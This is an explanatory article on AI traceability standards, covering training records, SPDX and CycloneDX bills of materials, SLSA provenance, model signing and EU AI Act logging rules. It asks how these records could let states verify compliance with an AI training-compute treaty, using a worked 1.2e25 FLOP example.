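# Traceability standards for AI systems and how they could make treaty compliance provable

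## What traceability is and what a treaty would need it to prove

Traceability, in artificial intelligence, is the ability to follow a model or one of its outputs back to the data, code, computation and decisions that produced it. Engineers want it so they can find out, for example, which batch of data introduced a fault or which version of a model produced a given answer. Traceability standards specify what a developer has to record about training, deployment and outputs, and in what form, so that somebody else can check it later. Researchers in arms control and computer security have more recently asked whether the same records could show that a state is complying with a treaty. If two rival states agreed to limit what they do with AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and neither would trust the other's records without a way to check them.

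The inspected party is the company or state that has to show it has complied. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call it the "Prover", a term from computer security, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. The verifier is the body or state that checks compliance. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. A declaration is the inspected party's own statement of what computing hardware it has and what it used that hardware for.

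A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. Training adjusts those numbers using a large body of data, which for text is divided into tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Compute means either the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication), or the hardware that does the calculating. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A company that publishes a checkpoint's hash in March commits itself to that checkpoint without revealing it, because a different checkpoint substituted in June would not match the hash. A digital signature is a code computed from a file and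 a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed exactly that file.

### Records, attestations and proofs

Discussions of AI oversight often run together three things that carry very different weight as evidence.

If a training log has an entry for 10 trillion tokens, the verifier knows little more than that a person or program recorded that figure. A hash lets the verifier check that nobody has altered the log since the company published the hash, and a signature lets it check whose log it is. Neither shows whether the entry was true when it was recorded.

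An attestation is a statement signed by a machine, usually about which software ran on it. Attestations stop staff from entering whatever they like, but the verifier then has to trust the chip's design, its manufacturer and the secret key inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies that key as the main weakness of chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

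For a treaty, a proof is something that an outsider can test and that could fail the test. A verifier might start from a declared checkpoint, repeat a stretch of training with the declared code and data, and see whether the result matches the next declared checkpoint. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical version, establish that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Proofs require more from both sides than records do. Repeating a stretch of training takes hardware and access to the weights, data and code, which AI companies guard most closely, so Baker and colleagues assume that any such checking would need technology to keep that material confidential.

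### A rule, a run and a cluster

What a treaty would need to prove depends on its rule. In August 2026 War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, published an analysis of a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow the run to be monitored. The agreement is deliberately modest, with no cap on capabilities. Both sides would keep developing AI, but each would have warning of the other's large training runs.

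Put numbers on it. Let the threshold be 1e25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A company, the inspected party, plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. So the run needs

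6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2e25 FLOP,

which is 20 per cent over the threshold. The company must declare it and let the verifier monitor it.

The company has a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. If each chip can perform 1e15 operations per second at its peak and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the cluster does 4e18 FLOP per second and finishes the run in about 35 days. These are round figures for a chip like Nvidia's H100. The run is small by the standards of the leading companies, whose development Baker and colleagues put near hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. It still falls within what they call large-scale use, the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months, because 10,000 chips for 35 days is about the same as 4,000 chips for three months.

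At 35 days per run, the same cluster could complete ten runs of this size in a year. A perfect record of the declared run would therefore account for about a tenth of what the hardware could have done in that year, and the verifier would know nothing about the rest.

A threshold like this is a rough proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, a run below 1e25 FLOP may produce a model that once required a run well above it. Baker and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside, saying that a verifier can establish that a company followed a technical rule, but that whether the rule achieves its purpose needs a separate analysis.

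### Four claims that add up to compliance

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into checking four claims. If all four are true, the inspected party cannot have used large amounts of compute in breach of the rule. The table pairs each claim with a way the company in the example could make it false.

| What the verifier must confirm | How the company could break it |
|---|---|
| Declared uses are described accurately | It declares 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. The run appears to need 9.6e24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and escapes monitoring. |
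| Declared uses obey the rule | It describes the run truthfully, but declares it only after training has begun. |
| Known clusters have no undeclared uses | It leaves five weeks of the cluster's time out of its declaration and trains the model then. |
| There are no hidden clusters | It trains the model on another 10,000 chips that the verifier has never heard of. |

Together, the four claims prove that every large use of the inspected party's AI compute obeyed the rule. Each use ran on some cluster. If there are no hidden clusters, the verifier knows about that cluster. If known clusters have no undeclared uses, the use appears in a declaration. If declarations are accurate, the use was what its declaration describes. If everything the declarations describe obeys the rule, so did this use. The proof needs all four claims.

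Baker and colleagues adapted the framework from one that the IAEA uses, and they took the distinction between correctness and completeness from nuclear safeguards. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the inspected party had to declare. Understating the token count by 2 trillion makes a declaration incorrect, while omitting five weeks or a whole cluster makes it incomplete. A correct and complete declaration doesn't prove that a company obeyed the rule, since the declaration can admit to a breach.

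Traceability helps prove some of these properties more than others. It works backwards from a model or an output to its origins, so it suits checking whether a declared run happened as described. Completeness concerns the models that nobody has handed over, so the verifier has nothing to trace and must instead start from the hardware and establish what every chip was doing. This is why the framework counts compute. Clusters of thousands of chips are bulky and have fewer innocent uses than electricity, whose consumption therefore shows little about AI. Algorithms and data take up so little physical space that searching for them would be far more intrusive.

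### The weakest claim sets the strength of the whole

No verifier will be certain of any of the four claims, so what matters in practice is how likely it is to catch a violation of each. In an invented example, it would catch a false description 95 times in 100, a breach in a truthful declaration 99 times, an undeclared run on a known cluster 80 times and a run on a hidden cluster 40 times. A government that has decided to cheat needs only one method, and it will choose the hidden cluster. The regime's overall detection rate is therefore about 40 in 100, and spending money to catch false descriptions 99 times instead of 95 would not raise it.

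Baker and colleagues qualify this argument in two ways. First, some routes cost more than others. A second cluster of 10,000 chips is an expensive way to evade a rule, and a government might accept a higher risk of discovery to avoid paying for it. Second, small violations can add up. The company could do 6e24 FLOP of training in undeclared hours on its known cluster and another 6e24 on a hidden one, completing the same 1.2e25 FLOP run with each part below the threshold. To address this, they propose a margin. If the verifier looks for anything above 5e24 FLOP in each place, half the treaty's threshold, both parts are large enough to count. But a margin makes verification harder, because small violations are difficult to distinguish from statistical noise using methods that rely on sampling and estimates.

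Better standards for training records would strengthen the check on accuracy but do very little to expose hidden clusters. By the weakest-link argument, a treaty with excellent records could therefore still be only as strong as its ability to find chips.

Engineers cannot settle how much doubt a government should accept. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence only as an illustration of what a verifier might consider sufficient. A precedent recalled in War on the Rocks dates from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The talks on a comprehensive ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground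 tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection. "Provable" compliance with an AI treaty would similarly have to mean evidence that the other side can test for itself and that leaves no more doubt than it has agreed to accept.

### Where the diplomacy stands

As of late November 2026, no AI treaty with an inspectorate is known to exist, though there are drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training. No government has adopted it. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other.

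In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and stressed that they were asking for mechanisms to coordinate later, not for a change of pace now. The technical literature supports their view that the tools are missing. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used, although inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

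Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Beijing's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is the same in substance but uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, and the National Law Review pointed out that it has no penalties and no agency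 to supervise it.

Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, which Global Times carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is close to Bessent's version but much less specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans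 in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments have also yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

Measured against the four claims, these arrangements are at a very early stage. None of the published terms obliges either state to declare a training run or a cluster, so a verifier would have no declaration to test for correctness or completeness. The incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report. The Shenzhen understanding concerns who authorises a military action, which even complete records of training compute would not show. The mood in Washington is also unfavourable to an inspectorate. VOA quoted Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20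 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

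## Recording how a model was trained

Companies that train large models already keep training records because engineers need them to restart crashed runs and explain bad results. Under a treaty, verifiers would use these records too. If a company declared a run of 10 trillion tokens, a verifier would first check whether the training record supported or contradicted that figure.

### What the record would hold

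The record starts with the data. It lists each dataset used, its source, the number of tokens it contributed, and a hash of each file. Baker and colleagues list a limit on models specialised for military use as a possible treaty rule, which could take the form of restrictions on training with weapons data. Their methods can verify compliance with a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily with a rule about all of it, because breaking the stricter rule takes so little compute. In the running example, one token in 10,000 amounts to a billion tokens, which the cluster processes in five minutes.

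The record also includes the filtering steps, the code that removed duplicates, spam or dangerous material. A treaty might require developers to remove instructions for making pathogens. A verifier could check this without the filter by searching the remaining data, but nobody can read 10 trillion tokens. Rerunning the declared filter on a sample of the raw data is a quick way to learn whether it works as claimed.

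The code version and the settings, called hyperparameters, determine what the chips did with the data. Hyperparameters include the number of layers in the model, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (how many tokens the model processes before each step). These entries help show whether a model crosses a compute threshold, because they determine the number of parameters used to estimate training compute.

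Anyone repeating a training run needs the random seed and the order of the data, even though no rule depends on them directly. A seed is the starting number for a program that produces random-looking numbers, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Training uses that sequence to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. A verifier who had everything except the seed and the order would get different weights from the company's and learn little from the difference.

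Checkpoints are useful for verifying compliance with rules that apply during training. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to test models at regular intervals of training compute and to stop developing a model while it poses unmanageable risks. If a test were required every 2e24 FLOP, the company in the example would have to run six, each on a checkpoint that the verifier could tie to that point in the run. To check that development had stopped, the verifier would compare the last permitted checkpoint with the model in use, because further training would have changed the weights.

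The hardware entry gives the number and type of chips and the times when the run started and finished. It provides a second estimate of total compute, since 10,000 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 35 days also comes to 1.2e25 FLOP. If a company reported 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion and left the hardware entry unchanged, a verifier would see that the two estimates disagreed. To make them match, the company would also have to lower the claimed efficiency to 32 per cent, a figure the verifier couldn't immediately reject.

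Few companies release a model straight from its main training run. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Either can defeat a rule that covers only the main run. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or specialise it for weapons work, and distillation can pass a restricted model's abilities to a model whose own training looks harmless. Verifying a halt or a limit on military models therefore requires records of both fine-tuning and distillation.

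Evaluation results help check compliance with any rule that makes release depend on passing a test. The entry needs a hash of the exact checkpoint that the company tested, because otherwise the company could test a safer version and deploy another. Scher and Thiergart list confirming that the right model is being tested as one of the main difficulties in evaluating a rival's AI.

### What European law requires

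The European Union's AI Act already requires part of this record. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices, the type and provenance of the data, the methods of cleaning and filtering it, the number of data points, the compute in FLOP, the training time and the energy consumption.

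The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, the same threshold as in the example. The company would therefore have to provide a longer version of the documentation, with its evaluation results, adversarial testing and a description of adaptations such as fine-tuning. Annex XI does not mention seeds, data order or checkpoints. An official could learn from the documentation how the company says it trained the model, but could not repeat any part of the training.

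Article 53 also requires a public summary of the training content, for which the Commission published a template in July 2025. Providers name the large public datasets they used, describe data from private sources, users and other models, and list the web domains that supplied most of their scraped text. They report the amount of text by ticking a range, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The true figure of 10 trillion and the false figure of 8 trillion both fall within that range, so the summary would not help a verifier detect the false declaration in the example. The Commission designed the template mainly for copyright holders and others who want to know whose material was used, and they don't need a more exact figure.

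### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product. Software companies borrowed the idea so that, when someone finds a flaw in a widely shared piece of code, buyers can check whether their products contain it. Two formats now extend such lists to AI. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, hosts System Package Data Exchange (SPDX). Version 3.0.1, published in December 2024, covers models and datasets as well as software (SPDX, 2024). OWASP, a software-security foundation, runs the other format, CycloneDX. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) makes version 1.7 of CycloneDX a formal standard.

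| Item in the record | AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | SPDX 3.0.1 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and sources | Type, provenance, number of data points | `originatedBy`, `downloadLocation`, `dataCollectionProcess`, `datasetSize` | `datasets` |
| Filtering | Curation methods | `dataPreprocessing` | Description within the dataset's entry |
| Code and settings | Design choices, training methods | `hyperparameter`, plus the Build profile | `formulation`, `cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter` |
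| Seeds and data order | Not mentioned | No field of their own | No field of their own |
| Checkpoints | Not mentioned | No field of their own | No field of their own |
| Hardware | Computational resources | No AI field for chip type or number | `formulation`, with a component of type `device` |
| Total compute | FLOP and training time | Energy only: `trainingEnergyConsumption` | Energy only |
| Fine-tuning and distillation | Adaptations, for systemic-risk models | `informationAboutTraining`, `finetuningEnergyConsumption` | `pedigree`, with `ancestors` and `descendants` |
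| Evaluation results | Required | `metric`, `metricDecisionThreshold` | `quantitativeAnalysis` |

Both formats let a company omit details that a verifier would need. A company could put a seed in `hyperparameter`, because SPDX's *hyperparameter* page allows any setting as a name with a value, and it could list every checkpoint as a separate component, but neither format requires it to. Total compute, the number that a threshold treaty depends on, has no field of its own. In SPDX it would probably go in `informationAboutTraining`, along with the data, the algorithms and the fine-tuning. SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* page defines that field as a single string of text, so a program can't reliably extract a token count and check it against another entry.

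SPDX groups its fields into profiles, of which only Core is mandatory. The conformance rule for the *AI* profile requires a file to state the licence that the model's supplier declares and the licence that the file's author concludes is correct, but it does not mention training. The working group deliberately kept its demands low. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group considered 103 candidate fields, kept 36, and made five mandatory for models and six for datasets. Practitioners had objected to earlier drafts that tried to capture everything, because most organisations don't keep such detailed information. Keeping demands low was sensible for a voluntary standard that needed users. A treaty would have to put completeness ahead of ease of adoption, because an inspected party with something to hide would leave every optional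 field blank.

CycloneDX offers more structure for recording the training itself. A `formulation` entry can hold the software, the chips and a workflow divided into tasks, with the inputs and outputs of each. An example in CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, mistakenly lists a library that lets Nvidia chips exchange data as version 2.19.3 in one field and 2.29.2 in the two identifiers below it. A program could catch that mismatch, but if the file had listed 2.19.3 throughout for a run that used 2.29.2, nothing in the file would have revealed the error.

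Evidence of use is limited. Rajbahadur and colleagues report one industrial trial, at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. The SPDX fields covered everything on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists, and automatic tools could fill in 40 per cent of the fields for models from outside suppliers. The trial didn't test whether the information was true. The researchers also compared SPDX with Articles 49 and 60 of the AI Act, on registering and testing high-risk systems, and found a place for 13 of 14 items, but they left out Article 53. In ten interviews with practitioners, the main theme was that current tracing of AI systems is ad hoc and inadequate. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, lacked a complete model card, the short description meant to accompany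 each model.

SPDX is expanding to cover hardware. The first release candidate of version 3.1 went out for review in January 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new profiles for hardware and for operations, and the operations profile can record a product's export-control classification. The roadmap for the next candidate includes, as an example, real-time monitoring of shipments of GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI training. For a treaty, tracking hardware may matter more than better fields for describing training, because it could help expose hidden computing clusters.

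### Build provenance and signatures

A bill of materials lists what went into a model. It doesn't have to show who vouches for the list or whether the files a buyer receives match it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) addresses the question of who vouches for the list. Google proposed it in 2021, and it now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Version 1 of its provenance format records how a piece of software was built. The `externalParameters` field holds the user's instructions, `resolvedDependencies` lists the inputs with their hashes, `builder.id` identifies the system that did the work, and `startedOn` and `finishedOn` give the start and end times.

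At SLSA's build level 1, anybody may write the provenance record. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it, and at level 3 the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the user's own build steps. Applied to training, level 3 would stop a single engineer from quietly changing the token count, but it wouldn't stop the company, which runs the service itself or uses a cloud provider under the same government. A training run also doesn't fit well into a format that describes one build with one start and one finish. In 35 days on 10,000 chips, machines fail, engineers restart from the last checkpoint, and they may change the data or the learning rate. Each stretch would need its own provenance record, linked to the previous one.

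The 2025 OpenSSF Model Signing specification covers a model's finished files. A developer hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it, and anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes to check the files. Nvidia has adopted the specification for the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Under a treaty, a signed manifest could tie an evaluation result to the weights that a company later deployed, but it doesn't record how the company trained them.

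### The size of a full record

For most items, storage is no obstacle. The code and settings take up a few megabytes, and 10 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each make 40 terabytes. Checkpoints are the bulky part. With batches of 10 million tokens, the run in the example has 1 million steps of about three seconds each. If the company saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it saves one every 50 minutes and has 1,000 by the end. A checkpoint from which training can resume holds more than the weights, since the training algorithm also keeps running averages for each parameter. At 16 bytes per parameter,

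200 billion × 16 bytes = 3.2 terabytes per checkpoint,

or 3.2 petabytes for all 1,000. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the company would pay $64,000 a month to keep them. The run itself takes about 8.3 million chip-hours, which would cost some $17 million at $2 an hour. A full record is therefore affordable, although a year of storage would add nearly 5 per cent to the bill.

If the company keeps only hashes, it needs a hundred-billionth of the space, because a common type of hash is 32 bytes long and 1,000 of them fit in 32 kilobytes. Hashes are also far easier to hand to a rival state. But nobody can turn a hash back into a checkpoint. If the company has deleted the files, the verifier can't load the model as it stood at step 400,000 and test it for dangerous abilities. To repeat steps 400,000 to 401,000, it would have to redo the training from the first step. Even then,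 a single rounding difference in one weight would produce a completely different hash, so the verifier couldn't distinguish an honest run with slight numerical noise from a false declaration.

A better arrangement would be for the verifier to hold the 1,000 hashes and the company to hold the 1,000 checkpoints. The treaty would oblige the company to produce any checkpoint the verifier picks, so the verifier can compare it with the matching hash. The company might want to save space by keeping only every fiftieth checkpoint, which would cut the store to 64 terabytes, but the verifier's checks would then take much longer. Repeating the 1,000 steps between one checkpoint and the next takes 1.2e22 FLOP, or about three and a half days on 100 chips of the same kind. If only every fiftieth checkpoint were kept, the verifier would have to repeat 50,000 steps, which would take the same 100 chips almost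 six months.

### Records for readers who trust the author

These instruments assume that nobody will falsify the whole document, which a treaty couldn't assume. A buyer who receives a bill of materials usually has a contract with the seller, and a security team reads one to find flaws that the seller would also like to fix. CycloneDX even lets authors vouch that their own list is complete, by setting `aggregate` to `complete` in its composition entry. The field is useful between companies that trust each other, but a state that was cheating would also set it to `complete`.

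The AI Office depends less on trust because the EU AI Act gives the Commission powers to check and punish. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying false information. It can also request access to the model, including source code, to evaluate it. These powers work because the provider wants to sell in Europe and European courts will enforce the fine. The United States and China could not fine each other's laboratories for a misleading annex.

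These formats could give a treaty a shared vocabulary. If both sides wrote their declarations in SPDX, for example, they wouldn't have to argue about what counts as a dataset. The drafters would still have to add the missing fields, make them compulsory, and require the company to hand over the hashes during training, before it knows which parts the verifier will check. Even then, a company may be unable to complete some fields. Rajbahadur and colleagues point out that the sources of even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known datasets in the field, are not fully disclosed. A company that trained on them could honestly leave the entry incomplete, and the verifier would have to decide whether to believe that the missing information was unavailable.

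### Where one run ends

A threshold of 1e25 FLOP per run requires a rule for which compute counts as part of the run. Suppose the company uses 9e24 FLOP on the main run and another 4e24 on post-training, the stages that turn a predictor of text into an assistant or a problem-solver. Each figure is below the threshold, but together they total 1.3e25. Under the AI Act's recitals, the total includes all compute meant to enhance a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model wrote). The Commission's guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, which would be about 4e24 FLOP for the model in this example. Scher and Thiergart, who built their example rule around the main run, expect that later agreements may have to cover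 post-training or the use of finished models.

When a model is trained on synthetic data, a treaty has to specify how much of the compute behind that data to count. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a 200-billion-parameter model that generates 5 trillion tokens uses 2e24 FLOP. A treaty can easily add that to the total, but it is less clear whether it should also count the compute used to train the model that generated the tokens. If the company distils its 1.2e25 FLOP model into one with 20 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens, the smaller model's own training takes 1.2e24 FLOP. That is about a tenth of the threshold, though much of the smaller model's ability came from a model above it. Ignoring the larger model's training would let companies use distillation to avoid the threshold, but counting it in full would mean monitoring every small model derived from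 a large one, including many that are harmless.

Merged models make total training compute even harder to calculate. Developers can average the weights of two models with the same architecture, which takes almost no compute and sometimes gives a model with the strengths of both. If each parent took 8e24 FLOP to train, adding them gives 1.6e25, which is over the threshold. But if both parents were fine-tuned from one base model that took 7e24, with 1e24 of extra training each, the true total is 9e24, which is under it. The verifier can tell these cases apart only if the record shows the whole family tree, with each ancestor counted once. CycloneDX's `ancestors` entries can describe such a tree. Rajbahadur and colleagues planned fields for fine-tuning lineage in SPDX 3.1, whose records Bennet describes as a knowledge graph. In either format, whoever writes the record decides which ancestors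 to list.

Even an honest developer can't record all of a model's ancestry. Chatbot text is now common on the web, so a company that trains on scraped web pages trains partly on the outputs of other companies' models, and it can't tell which pages those models wrote. The drafters would probably have to set a share of the training data below which another model doesn't count as an ancestor. A company that wanted to distil a rival's restricted model would then keep that model's outputs just below the threshold.

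## Logging what a deployed system does

A training record ends when the weights are final. When the company in the example deploys its model, its engineers start a log, in which the system records events as they happen. They use it to find out why a service failed or who misused it. Treaty verifiers would want the log to check any rule on how finished models are used. It could also help them check a rule on training. If the company generates 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, the log of the model that generated them should show the same amount of output.

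### One request, from prompt to action

Suppose the company sells access to its 200-billion-parameter model and a bank builds an agent on it. An agent is a system in which the model calls tools, such as a database search or an email program, reads the results and chooses the next step. A loan officer asks the agent to assess an application and send the customer an offer. A thorough log of that request might look like this.

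| Time | Event | What the entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Request | The officer's user number and the text of the request |
| 09:14:02 | Configuration | A hash of the model's weights, the version of the bank's standing instructions, and the safeguards in force, including a rule that a person must approve any offer above €10,000 |
| 09:14:04 | Tool call | The agent's query to a credit register and the register's reply |
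| 09:14:09 | Output | A recommendation to lend €15,000 |
| 09:14:09 | Safeguard | The €10,000 rule stops the offer |
| 09:21:40 | Human override | The officer's user number and a new amount, €9,000 |
| 09:21:41 | Tool call | The email containing the offer and the mail server's receipt |

Every log entry also includes the request number and a pointer to the entry before it. Without these, nobody could tell which credit query led to which email on a system that handles thousands of requests a minute.

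If the customer asks why the bank offered her €9,000, an investigator can trace the email back to the officer's decision. Without the override entry, the model would appear to have chosen the amount. If an offer of €15,000 had gone out unapproved, the configuration entry would help the investigator tell whether the safeguard had failed or somebody had switched it off.

A product name wouldn't identify the model, because a developer can replace the weights behind a name without telling customers. Even with the right weights, the investigator might not get the same recommendation again, because models usually pick each token partly at random. The log would also need the random seed and the settings that control how tokens are picked.

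The entries are probably split between the bank and the company. The bank knows which officer made the request, and the company, which runs the model on its own servers, knows which weights were used to answer it. To match the entries, somebody needs access to both sets and a request number that appears in each.

Storage costs very little. At 2 FLOP per parameter, this model needs 4e11 FLOP to generate a token. If the company's 10,000 chips reach 10 per cent of their peak speed when generating text, a lower share than in training, they perform 1e18 FLOP per second and produce 2.5 million tokens a second, or 216 billion a day. At 4 bytes per token, six months of output takes up about 157 terabytes, which would cost about $3,100 a month to store at the earlier price of $20 per terabyte. The chips would cost $480,000 a day at $2 an hour each. Prompts and tool results could make the log several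 times larger, but storing it would still cost far less than running the chips.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, sorting job applications and triaging emergency calls. The bank's agent falls under this annex. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products that may contain AI, such as lifts and medical devices.

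According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime". The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider, the organisation that put the system on the market or into service, to monitor it afterwards;
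- letting the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* interprets "automatic" as ruling out manually written records, and "lifetime" as running from deployment until the operator retires the system. It also cites Article 13, which requires providers to explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs.

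Article 12 requires systems to be able to make logs, and Articles 19 and 26(6) require organisations to keep them. Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as the appliedAI Institute explains in its guide to record-keeping.

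None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for Annex I systems is now 2 August 2028. One reason given in the regulation's preamble is the delay in preparing technical standards.

Systems already in use on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank launched its agent in November 2027 and never redesigned it, Article 12 would never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

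### What the law leaves open

The Act doesn't specify a format for logs or, for most systems, the fields they must include. The bank could meet the three purposes with the seven entries above or fewer, and the law doesn't explicitly require a hash of the weights.

Remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database from a distance, is the exception. Its logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data behind any match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. They don't have to include the input data for searches that found no match, so an inspector couldn't rely on them to learn whom the police had looked for without success. Still, legislators were able to write a list of compulsory fields into law, and treaty drafters could do the same.

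Article 12 also doesn't mention protection against alteration. Help Net Security's contributor argues that a log its owner can silently edit has no value as evidence. That goes too far, because the customer has her own copy of the email and the credit register may have a record of the query. He is also building a tool that signs log entries, so he has an interest in the gap. He proposes signing each action with a key that the agent doesn't hold and linking each signature to the one before. This would make it hard for an agent to alter the record of its own actions, but a company that holds the key could still sign a false entry.

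The Omnibus lets the AI Office fine operators under its direct supervision for up to five years after an infringement, but the retention rule lets those operators delete a log after six months if that period suits the system's purpose. The AI Office can order them to retain data and documents, but the order helps only if it arrives before they delete the log. A treaty verifier would have the same problem with a violation that came to light the following year. A longer retention period would preserve the evidence but reduce the privacy of everyone whose words are in the log.

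The logging duty may also not apply to the company that trained the model. Help Net Security points out that a general-purpose model doesn't itself become high-risk when somebody uses it in a high-risk system. The bank built the system, so it takes on the provider's duties, while the company keeps its separate duties as a model provider, such as the documentation under Article 53. The bank has to keep only the logs under its own control. The hash that identifies the weights is on the company's servers, so Articles 19 and 26 don't require the bank to keep it.

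### Two unfinished standards

Two technical standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and prEN 18229-1 is a draft (hence "prEN") from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. The international standard contains the technical foundations, and the European one connects them to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) attributes this division of work to the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which ISO and CEN avoid developing the same standard twice.

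| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Common capabilities and requirements for logging in any AI system | Logging for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service |
| Events to log | Events from operation, automated monitoring and human oversight | Events that bear on risk, substantial modification and monitoring under the Act |
| Special rules | Access to logs for users, providers and third parties | Remote biometric identification |
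| Information model | An example, in an annex | Refers to ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Stage in June 2026 | Final draft | Public enquiry |

In the November 2025 draft of the international standard, *Artificial intelligence*, sold by iTeh Standards, a log entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event (such as "user override"), the data itself, and a severity rating. None of these fields is reserved for the model's version, so the bank would have to put its hash in the identifier or the data.

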